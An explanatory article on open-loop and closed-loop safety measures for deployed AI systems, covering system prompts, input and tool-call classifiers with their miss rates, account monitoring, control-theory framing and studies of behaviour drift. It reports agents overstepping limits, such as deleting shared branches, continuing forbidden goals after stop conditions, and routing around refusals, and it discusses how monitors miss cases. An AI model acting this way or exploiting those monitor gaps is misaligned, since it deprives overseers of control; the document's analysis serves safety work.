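# Open-loop and closed-loop safety measures in deployed AI systems

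## The layers of a deployed AI system and the basic terms of control

Open-loop and closed-loop safety measures are two ways to keep an AI system's behaviour within limits. The terms come from control engineering, which is used to design thermostats, cruise control and autopilots. An open-loop controller follows a preset plan without measuring the result. A closed-loop controller, or feedback controller, measures the result, compares it with the desired one and acts on the difference.

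Most commercial products built on language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) combine several open-loop and closed-loop measures. Written instructions that a developer gives the model before anyone uses it are open-loop if nothing checks what the model then does. A program that inspects the model's output and stops it when something is wrong is closed-loop. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's published rules for model behaviour, notes that users deal with a system that includes monitoring and policy enforcement as well as the model itself. Different people control these layers, which change at very different speeds.

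### One request, layer by layer

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that can edit files and run commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". (A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code.) The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete a batch of them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

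Before the request arrives, the model exists as a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training has adjusted until the model's output resembles what the developer wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) distinguishes three parties: Anthropic, which trains the model; operators, which build products on it through a programming interface (API); and users, who talk to those products. Only Anthropic can change its models' weights, and it doesn't do so between releases. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes training from human ratings as a control loop in which the ratings are the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller. That loop stops when training ends, which is one reason classifying safety measures takes some care.

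The system prompt is the layer above the weights, a text that the product's operator places at the start of every conversation. Anthropic writes the prompt for its own apps and revises it from time to time. According to its documentation page *System prompts*, those revisions do not apply to the API, so other operators' products do not inherit them. A prompt can change while the model stays the same. For example, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic replaced Claude Haiku 4.5's October 2025 prompt in January 2026. Users can add their own instructions, within limits. OpenAI divides its rules into hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, and defaults, which they can. The company acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the published rules.

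The request next goes to an input filter, usually a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that sorts text into categories such as "allowed" and "blocked". When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. A request that triggers one of them goes to a less capable model, and the user receives a notice. The developer sets these filters and can sell the same weights with different ones. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

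A request to tidy up branches would presumably pass. The model then generates its response one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, predicting each new token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated. The response can therefore be stopped partway through. An output filter checks the response, either as it is generated or once it is complete. The developer controls this layer too, and Fable 5's classifiers cover harmful outputs as well as harmful requests.

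In an agent, some of the output is a tool call: a structured instruction to run a program, such as the command that deletes the branches. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to check some of these calls before they run. The classifier does not check file reads, file searches or edits to files inside the project. It compares most other actions, including shell commands, with a list of rules and the user's request. It would block the deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible. The agent then receives the refusal with a reason and can look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person. More people can influence this layer than any other. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users can switch to another mode with a keystroke, and a company's administrators can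 fix the default or turn auto mode off.

Account review looks at activity across multiple conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests that may not look alarming individually. It lists this kind of offline monitoring alongside access controls, safety training and classifiers. The remedy is to restrict or close the account, which only the company that runs the service can do.

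The last layer is the later update, in which the developer changes any of the layers above in response to what went wrong. Within days of Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers had reported a way past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, trained in response, that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. An update can also loosen a safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in August 2026. Updates like these take weeks, which is a drawback, whereas a check on a tool call has to finish before the command runs.

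### A heater on a timer and a heater on a thermostat

Control engineers have standard terms for arrangements like these, which a heated room can illustrate. The room and its heater are the controlled system. The temperature the owner wants, say 20 °C, is the setpoint. A cold night or an open window is a disturbance, which is something the designer did not choose that pushes the temperature away from the setpoint.

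A heater on a timer runs for the same two hours every evening, whatever the temperature of the room. This is open-loop control. A timer is cheap and works well enough as long as every evening resembles the one for which the owner set it. A thermostat adds a sensor and an actuator. The sensor, a thermometer, measures the room's temperature, and the actuator, the heater's switch, changes the heat output. The thermostat compares the measurement with the setpoint, or target temperature, and turns the heat up or down accordingly. This path from result back to action is called feedback.

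Feedforward control acts on a measured input before its effect on the output is known. For example, a heating system with an outdoor thermometer can turn up the heat as soon as the night turns cold, before the room cools. This is faster than feedback, but the outdoor thermometer can't detect that someone has opened a window.

In the branch example, the agent is the controlled system. The setpoint is a written policy, roughly that the agent should take no dangerous action the user has not authorised. Disturbances include a vague request, a misunderstanding about which branches other people share, and a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The classifier on tool calls is the sensor, and the code that refuses to run the command is the actuator. An input filter is like the outdoor thermometer, because it measures the request and acts before the agent produces any output.

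The comparison with a thermostat is inexact in one respect, because a temperature setpoint is a number, whereas Anthropic supplies more than twenty rules about what to block. Users can edit these rules, and a classifier has to interpret them. This makes measuring the behaviour much harder to separate from judging it against the policy than it is in a thermostat.

An actuator can treat cases differently only if its sensor can distinguish them. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 under export controls, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic explains that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

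### A worked example of drift

Suppose x measures some aspect of behaviour that should stay at 0, and each turn an unforeseen influence raises x by 0.1. Without feedback, these increases add up, and x reaches 5 after 50 turns.

Now add a sensor and an actuator. Each turn, the controller takes the measured value m and subtracts half of it:

x(next) = x + 0.1 − 0.5 × m

If the sensor is accurate, m equals x. Starting from 0, x rises to 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, and the remaining distance to 0.2 halves every turn. It settles at 0.2, where the correction, half of 0.2, cancels the push of 0.1. If the sensor reads 1 too low, m equals x − 1, and x settles at 1.2, where half of (x − 1) equals 0.1.

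| Turn | No feedback | Feedback, accurate sensor | Feedback, sensor reads 1 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.175 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Feedback corrects errors that nobody predicted, because the correction term, 0.5 × m, requires no information about the size or cause of the push. If the push triples to 0.3, x still settles, at 0.6, whereas without feedback it would reach 15 after 50 turns. A designer who knew about the original push could do better with an open-loop measure that subtracts a fixed 0.1 each turn, which would hold x at exactly 0. But how well that measure works depends on how accurate the forecast is. Against a push of 0.3, it would leave 0.2 uncorrected every turn, and x would reach 10 after 50 turns.

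Feedback also passes on its sensor's error in full. The resting value of 1.2 is the earlier 0.2 plus the sensor's error of 1. A stronger correction, which subtracts all of the measured value instead of half, reduces the 0.2 to 0.1 but leaves the error of 1 unchanged. The fault does not show up in the readings either, because at rest the faulty sensor reports 1.2 − 1, or 0.2, which is what an accurate sensor would report at rest. Only a measurement from an instrument that does not share the fault would reveal it.

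The arithmetic is exact for the toy system but only an analogy for a language model. No single number measures how far a language model has strayed, the disturbances acting on it vary, and some come from people who choose them with the safeguard in mind. The dependence on the sensor still applies, and in most AI safety measures the sensor outputs a yes or a no.

### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

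A sensor with two possible answers can be wrong in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it passes. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Anthropic published both for the tool-call check in auto mode, using 52 dangerous actions from its employees' real sessions and 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Converted from percentages into approximate counts, the results are these:

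| | Blocked | Allowed | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 43 | 9 | 52 | miss rate 17% |
| Ordinary tool calls | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 | false-alarm rate 0.4% |

The two rates are calculated from separate totals, so neither gives the chance that a particular alarm is correct, which also depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. The classifier would stop about eight of those and about 40 harmless ones, so roughly five alarms in six would be false. The miss rate is the less certain of the two figures because it is based on 52 cases, and a standard 95% interval around it runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it, a type of error that has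 no equivalent in a thermostat.

A designer can usually lower either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate by accepting a rise in the other. The first pass of auto mode's classifier is quick and instructed to err towards blocking. It misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and flags 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower second pass re-examines the flagged calls, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Anthropic chose the opposite balance for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. They block many requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through.

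Both rates depend on the cases used to measure the sensor. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, built synthetic attacks to find the weak points of auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of them, though Anthropic warns against reading that figure as the miss rate on real traffic. A person who approves each action is also a sensor. In a separate study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a miss rate of 86%, while the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, a miss rate of 11%. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in the session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts,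 while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

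## When a safety measure counts as open-loop or closed-loop

The tool-call classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks a command before it runs and can stop it, which makes it closed-loop. Yet nothing in the classifier measures how often it is wrong, and in that respect it is open-loop. The label means little until someone specifies what the measure senses and over what period. An exact test needs both:

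*A measure is closed-loop with respect to a variable and a timescale if its action depends on a measurement of that variable made after earlier actions took effect.*

The variable is whatever the measure is meant to keep within limits, such as the content of a response or the share of harmful responses that get through. The timescale is how long one trip around the loop takes: a token, an action, a conversation, the life of an account or the interval between model updates. In a chat, one complete response counts as an action. The earlier actions may be the model's or those of other safeguards, so even a single check of a finished response can count as closed-loop.

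The test is whether the measure would act differently if the variable changed and everything else stayed the same. If someone opens a window, a thermostat runs the heater for longer and a timer does not. It doesn't matter whether the designer fixed the rule in advance. A thermostat's rule never changes, but it takes the room's temperature as an input.

Whether a measure counts as open-loop or closed-loop also depends on what the system includes. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of an automated production line with human quality control. A manager can treat the inspectors as separate overseers of the line or as part of the same system. The line alone is open-loop because it makes the next product the same way whatever the inspectors find, but including the inspectors makes the system closed-loop, since they respond to faults by rejecting products.

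### Hard cases

An input filter is feedforward, so it is open-loop with respect to the response. If an innocent-looking request produces a harmful response, the filter has already let the request through. The same filter is closed-loop over the conversation if it also reads the model's earlier replies, because a bad reply can then affect how the filter treats the next request. Auto mode has a similar component, which Anthropic calls a probe. It scans web pages, files and command output before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The probe does not measure whether the agent heeds the warning.

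An output filter with fixed rules is closed-loop with respect to each response but open-loop with respect to its own mistakes. Suppose 1,000 harmful responses a day reach a filter that misses 10% of them, so 100 get through. If users switch to a language in which the filter misses 30%, 300 get through. The filter keeps applying the same rules because it cannot distinguish the harmful responses it misses from harmless ones. Detecting the change requires another measurement, for example by having people review a random sample of the responses the filter passed.

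Training from human ratings counts as closed-loop while it is running, because each round of ratings measures a model that earlier rounds have changed. After release, a user's complaint does not change the model's next answer. If the developer trains the next version on those complaints, this creates a much slower loop that runs once per model update. Manheim and Homewood classify both system prompts and training from human feedback as control exercised in advance. Someone can remove that control by replacing the prompt or retraining the model, and neither measure can respond to the change.

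A log that nobody reads is like a sensor without an actuator, because it records what the system does but leads to no correction. Reading the log is not enough either. Manheim and Homewood point out that an audit helps only if its procedure can identify what went wrong. An off switch without a monitor has the opposite defect, because operators can stop the system but have no signal for when to do so.

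Some off switches may not work as actuators. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, tested an agent running on GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, on 900 high-risk tasks that included a restriction or a stop condition. The agent kept pursuing the forbidden goal in 63% of them, and two kinds of add-on safeguard reduced this only to 58% and 59%. Often the agent acknowledged the restriction and then looked for another route. The tasks were deliberately adversarial and the restrictions reached the agent as text, so these figures do not apply to a switch that ends the program from outside. Auto mode has such a switch, which terminates the process after too many refusals when no person is available to ask, whether or not the agent cooperates.

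A system prompt that tells the model to check its own work is harder to classify. The instruction is open-loop, because it stays the same whether or not the model follows it. If the model follows it by writing a draft, looking for errors and revising, those steps form a loop over one response. *CyberCorrect* (2026) describes self-correction as a loop in which the model is the controlled system and its errors are the disturbance. It also identifies what ordinary self-checking lacks, including a rule for when to stop and a way to return to an earlier draft if the revision is worse.

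The sensor in this loop is the model that made the errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it, and finds that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones. Its proposed explanation is that the errors strong models still make are deeper. Revision can also spoil correct answers, which is why *Correction and Corruption* (2026) measures the two effects separately. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) combines them in a formula, given here with simpler symbols:

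e(after) = e × (1 − d × p) + (1 − e) × f × b

Here e is the share of claims that are wrong before checking, d is the share of wrong claims that the check flags, and p is the share of those flagged claims that rewriting corrects. The harm depends on f, the share of correct claims that the check flags, and b, the share of those flagged claims that rewriting makes wrong.

Suppose e is 10%, d is 60%, f is 10% and b is 20%. If the model receives the right value from a reference source and p is 80%, the error rate falls to 7%. If the model relies on its own knowledge and p is 10%, the error rate rises to 11.2%. Both arrangements count as closed-loop because the test depends on how a measure is connected, not on how well it works.

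A person who approves every step without reading fails the test, because they would approve a dangerous command as readily as a harmless one. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone is little evidence that users approve without reading. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they evidently read some of what it shows them, though they may be rejecting plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

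Reading an approval prompt does not help if the prompt omits the relevant variable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a command that runs a script also approves whatever the script contains.

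Rules that users write in advance have a related weakness. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents found that a permission may not fit the context in which the agent later uses it. Experienced users seem to close the loop around the whole session rather than around each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that they turn on automatic approval more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often.

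### The common measures compared

The table applies the test to the measures in a typical deployment. "None" in the last column means the measure is open-loop at all five timescales unless somebody adds another sensor or actuator.

| Measure | What it senses | What it can change | How fast it acts | Timescale at which it is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing | The text at the start of a conversation | From the first token | None |
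| Finished training | Nothing after release | The model's general tendencies | At every token | Model update, if data from use feeds the next training run |
| Input filter | The request | Whether a model answers, and which one | Before the first token | None; conversation, if it reads earlier replies |
| Instruction to self-check | The model's own draft | The rest of the response | During the response | Action, if the model complies |
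| Streaming classifier | The response so far | Whether generation continues | During the response | Token |
| Output filter | The finished response | Whether the user receives it | Before delivery | Action |
| Tool-call classifier | The proposed command and the user's messages | Whether the command runs | Before the command | Action |
| Safety filter | The situation and the proposed action | Which action the agent takes | Before the action | Action |
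| Attentive human approval | The command or plan on display | Whether the agent proceeds | As fast as the person reads | Action |
| Approval without reading | Nothing | Nothing in practice | At once | None |
| Unread log | Any recorded activity | Nothing | Never | None |
| Off switch without a monitor | Nothing | Whether the system runs | At once, if someone presses it | None |
| Account review | Activity across conversations | Access to the service | After the activity | Account |
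| Retraining after incidents | Failures that testers or users report | Filters or weights | Weeks or longer | Model update |
| Containment protocols for untrusted models | The model's outputs and actions | What the model can affect | Depends on the protocol | Usually action or conversation |

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a similar division by timing, based on interviews with developers. The four forms of agent oversight are control in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review afterwards. Control in advance is open-loop unless someone revises it in response to results. Review afterwards is closed-loop only if its findings change a later action.

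### Nested loops

Auto mode has nested loops at several timescales. The innermost loop checks a single command. The next is the refusal counter, which covers the whole session. The outermost was a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research attacked the classifier. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

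The outer loop measures the classifier's miss rate, and the inner loop is open with respect to that rate. Control engineers usually make an inner loop much faster than the loop around it, so that they can treat the inner loop as settled when they design the outer one. The same reasoning applies here, because if Anthropic had changed the classifier every day, two weeks of test results would have described a mixture of classifiers.

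Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, extends this layered view to the whole of AI development. The paper's "Alignment Control Stack" has ten layers, each with its own measurements and means of control:

- **Layers 1–4** are hardware, system software, the AI framework (the software library for building models) and model architecture.
- **Layers 5–8** are training, behavioural output, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and preference and reward.
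- **Layers 9–10** are interactions among several agents and effects on society.

At the hardware layer, for instance, an operator can measure temperature and adjust processor speed. At the behavioural layer, a developer can score responses for toxicity and filter them. Problems at one layer can affect another. Bad training data can undermine an output filter, and harm to society may require changes to the training data. Perrier wants each layer to guarantee a level of performance that the next can rely on. This is an attractive way to combine safeguards, but it requires guarantees at the behavioural layers, where they are hardest to obtain.

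### The case for control theory as a framework

Perrier argues that formal control theory should be central to research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Millidge (2025), in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, makes a narrower argument about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves or build their successors. Together their arguments rest on five premises:

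1. AI systems meet disturbances that nobody predicted, and the resulting errors can accumulate.
2. No starting point is accurate enough to make later correction unnecessary. Millidge compares relying on one to aiming a rocket at Mars and never steering it.
3. Feedback can correct errors without predicting them, and a simple controller can often steer a complicated system.
4. Developers have, or can build, the necessary sensors and actuators. The sensors include behavioural tests and tools for inspecting a model's internals, and the actuators include further training.
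5. Safeguards at different layers affect one another, so developers need a common language for stating what each one achieves. Control theory already provides such a language for other technologies.

Recent work on AI agents supports the first premise. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that safety depends on how a whole interaction develops, because a conversation can become harmful even when each reply is acceptable on its own. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) likewise treats safety as a sequence of decisions, in which an agent may need to take a safe alternative action, not just refuse.

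The fourth premise is much weaker. One reader of Millidge's essay objected that the setpoint for an AI's values is vague and that nobody can reliably measure how far a model is from it. The reader added that if developers could measure this, they could simply train the model until it reached the setpoint and would not need control theory. That conclusion is too strong for deployed systems, where many disturbances arrive after training, but the measurement problem remains.

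Another reader thought that Millidge had misunderstood the pessimists. According to this reader, they fear that the first system will already have the wrong goals, not that small errors will grow. They fear that such a system will accept correction only while it is too weak to gain by resisting. If the pessimists are right, a sensor that measures only behaviour could show no problem throughout the period when correction was still possible.

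### Whether the theorems transfer

Most theorems in control theory start from equations that describe how a system responds to inputs and disturbances. Nobody has trustworthy equations of this kind for a language model's behaviour. Manheim and Homewood note that classical results on controllability assume a known system and sufficient feedback. Nosrati and colleagues conclude in their survey of the field that control with enforceable constraints and verifiable guarantees "remains largely unrealized".

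Perrier's own worked example illustrates the difficulty. In simplified form, it has two equations:

weights(next) = weights − update + noise

safety score = c × weights + noise

The controller has to keep the safety score near a target. If c is known and the noise follows a normal distribution, standard theory gives the best estimate of the weights and the best correction, and proves that using them together is optimal. The example assumes that the weights are hidden and their effect on behaviour is known, whereas the developer of a real language model can read every weight but does not know how the weights combine to produce behaviour.

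Some theorems apply to language models, but they cover less than a safety guarantee would need. Nosrati and colleagues describe one for a single self-attention layer, the component that lets a model relate each token to others in the text. The theorem identifies outputs that no prompt of a given length can produce from that layer, and the bound loosens in proportion to the prompt's length. It does not predict how a complete model will respond to a particular prompt.

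Perrier replies that control theory includes methods designed for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can give useful bounds. Millidge adds that a controller may need little more than an actuator that pushes in a known direction. Both replies are reasonable for engineering in general, but methods for uncertain systems usually need a limit on how large the uncertainty is, and nobody has established one for a language model that accepts arbitrary text. The direction of the push can also be unknown, as in the example above, where self-checking raised the error rate from 10% to 11.2%.

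The theorems are more useful when engineers understand the physics of the machine that a language model supervises. Du and Chan (2026) propose a nested arrangement in *Large Language Models in the Loop*. The model adjusts goals or limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the machine stable from one millisecond to the next. They treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance. If the conventional controller's output changes by at most L times any change in its settings, a mistake of size δ changes the output by at most L × δ. With L = 2 and δ = 0.1, the output is off by at most 0.2.

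Du and Chan call their stability argument "a design template, not a theorem", because each application has to establish its own bounds. They also name the lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Chat assistants have no inner loop with known physics to fall back on, so for them control theory is currently more useful for finding missing sensors, missing actuators and delays than for proving that behaviour will stay safe.

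### A loop around an AI and an AI in a loop

An AI system can itself be closed-loop. A coding agent that runs a command, reads the result and chooses its next command is a feedback controller, with the user's task as its setpoint. One argument for restricting such systems is that they might improve themselves without giving a person the chance to exercise judgement. An open-loop AI cannot improve its plan by observing the results, so someone else has to improve it, which gives a person that chance.

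The argument is strongest for systems that change their own training or build their successors. Applied as a general rule, it would cover much ordinary technology, including self-driving cars and industrial controllers, which already adjust to results within preset limits. It would also make agents much less useful, since an agent that cannot read an error message cannot correct its mistake.

An agent's own feedback loop can also undermine the safety loop around it. When auto mode refuses an action, for example, the agent may use that refusal as new information and try another route to the same goal. Anthropic instructs the agent not to circumvent refusals, and the refusal counter is a backstop in case it tries anyway.

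Models that seem equally safe in conversation can behave differently when they act through a loop. *SayDo* (2026) compared how six models handled hazardous laboratory and household tasks when they advised an imaginary robot in chat and when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm. Three models with publicly available weights accounted for the increase, while the other three showed no measurable change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the models with public weights, was as safe as OpenAI's models in chat, but its rate rose from 2% to 80% when it controlled the arm.

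## System prompts and finished training: what they hold and how behaviour drifts

Almost every commercial language model relies on two open-loop measures: a system prompt and the training that ended before release. Both influence every token the model generates, so their effectiveness depends on how well that influence lasts as a conversation gets longer or changes subject.

### How a system prompt acts

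A system prompt is text that the model processes in the same sequence as everything that follows, though training can make the model favour it over later text when the two conflict. For each new token, the model's attention gives every earlier token a weight. These weights add up to 1, so a longer conversation divides the same total among more tokens. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 500-token prompt would receive half of it when the context, including the prompt, was 1,000 tokens long, and 5% at 10,000.

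*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the system prompt's share of attention in one part of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This suggests that text from the other speaker draws attention away from the prompt more than length alone does.

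Li and colleagues also tested whether behaviour weakens during a conversation. They wrote 100 system prompts, each with a test question and a short program to score the answer. For "Always reply in French", the program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French. Two copies of a chatbot with different system prompts then talked for eight rounds. To test each round without affecting the conversation, the researchers afterwards replaced the other speaker's message with the test question. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's. The researchers point out that the two declines occurring together does not show that one caused the other.

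One remedy is to repeat the system prompt before the user's messages. Another, devised by Li and colleagues, increases the prompt's share of attention from s to s^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the other tokens' combined share falls from 96% to 80%. Repetition worked better than the attention method late in a conversation but worse early on. Both lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test, and repetition also uses space in the context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

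### How fine-tuning acts

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, shifts those probabilities towards responses the developer wants. The weights stay fixed after release, so the same text produces the same probabilities a year later.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training can therefore make a harmful response rare by changing only its opening. Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 50%, and the rest has a probability of 20% given that token. The whole answer then has a probability of 10%. If training cuts the first token's probability to 0.5%, the whole answer's probability falls to 0.1%, but the rest still has a probability of 20% whenever the response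 begins with that token.

Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), found that safety training in Gemma and Llama-2 models had most of its effect on the first few tokens of a response, so it did little to stop a response that began without a refusal. They proposed a form of fine-tuning that protects the probabilities of those early tokens, so that later training cannot easily change them.

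Later work tried to extend the effect of safety training further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with a standard one by measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. Shallow safety is therefore partly a result of how developers train models, and they can reduce it before release.

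*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and re-inserts them partway through a response. The model's internal state at those tokens separates harmful from harmless text much more clearly than its state at the response's own tokens. Reading that state while the model writes amounts to adding a sensor, so a safeguard that uses it is no longer purely open-loop.

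### What testing can guarantee

At best, either measure guarantees average behaviour on cases like those tested. If a developer tests a random sample of 3,000 conversations from those the model will handle and finds no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%. This is because a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such samples. A product that handles a million conversations a day could still have up to 1,000 daily failures.

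That calculation assumes that the model and prompt stay the same, that the scoring is correct and that future conversations resemble the sample. The last assumption can fail even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the model fails in 0.1% of short conversations and 5% of long ones. If long conversations make up 1% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is about 0.15%. If their share grows to 20%, the overall rate rises to about 1.1%, about seven times as high.

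Behaviour drift is a practical problem because many safety tests consist of a single request and reply. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) finds that a model can be very safe on the first turn and less safe later, though it does not attribute the decline to conversation length alone.

### Whether drift builds up

In the earlier worked example, each push added to the last, so without feedback the error grew for as long as the system ran. Recent measurements suggest that language models usually behave differently.

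*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured drift as the KL divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal academic tone, while the user increasingly asked for a more casual style. The other task used τ-bench, a set of simulated conversations with shops and airlines. The tested models played the customers, so those results show how well a model keeps to a role, not how safe an assistant is.

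Divergence went up and down but did not keep growing. Dongre and colleagues describe it with a recurrence, an equation that gives each value in terms of the one before:

D(next) = D + g(D) + noise − effect of any reminder

Here D is the divergence and g(D) is the model's systematic tendency to move from that level. If g(D) is negative when D is high, it acts as a restoring force that pulls the model back. To look for one, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change from turn to turn:

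change in D = a + b × D

A negative b suggests a restoring force, and D settles at −a/b, where its change is zero. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a resting level of 20.4. This resembles the closed-loop column of the earlier example, except that the correction comes from the model itself.

The evidence for a restoring force is weaker than the fit suggests. When the slope b is −1, the next value does not depend on the current one. The slopes for LLaMA-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1 were −1.05 and −0.96, which random variation around a fixed average would produce without a restoring force. With reminders, the slope for LLaMA-3.1-8B was −2.44. Taken literally, this would mean each deviation from the resting level was 44% larger than the last and in the opposite direction. Conversations this short are probably not enough to estimate the slope reliably. The data do count against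 steady growth, at least over the first several turns.

Dongre and colleagues also restated the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and scores from an AI judge rose by 16% to 27%. The reminders had a less consistent effect on the fitted resting level, which fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller LLaMA model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. These reminders are an open-loop measure because they come at preset turns. A closed-loop version would send one only when the divergence passed a limit, which would require running a trusted reference model alongside the product.

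*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured drift inside the model. The researchers recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of three openly available models when they answered as themselves and when they played as many as 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction, the Assistant Axis. The position of a reply's activations along this axis shows how closely the model resembles its usual assistant persona.

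Other AI models then played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models being tested stayed close to their usual persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written, although the earlier conversation had shaped that message.

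Lu and colleagues tested whether position on the axis matters for safety by prompting models to play a role and then asking harmful questions. Models further from the assistant persona gave harmful answers more often, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position alone is a poor measure of danger, because "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The researchers also used the axis to limit drift during generation, which is a form of steering.

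In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer interactions, using 57 real coding sessions donated by developers. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so the original session was undisturbed. A model whose behaviour had drifted might, for example, name Python as its favourite programming language when it normally says it has none. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of equal length.

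Researchers tested 23 models on one session with 9,643 agent steps. On a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 is the normal assistant manner, 17 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after filler text. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Text from unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect, so the kind of text seems to matter more than the history of any one session. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the normal manner in nearly all the models, though a control exchange that did not mention the persona repaired output formats as well as the reminder did.

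These results concern tone, and a preference for Python is harmless. The measured size of the shift also depends on which AI judge scores it. Five judges disagreed about whether the average shift was positive or negative, though they agreed on which models shifted more. In tests added in September 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6 barely changed.

Together, the newer studies suggest that drift is more a shift to a different level, set by the current context, than a gradual decline. If so, limiting conversation length would address only part of the problem. Developers would also need to test a wide range of contexts, including conversations with distressed users and long technical sessions.

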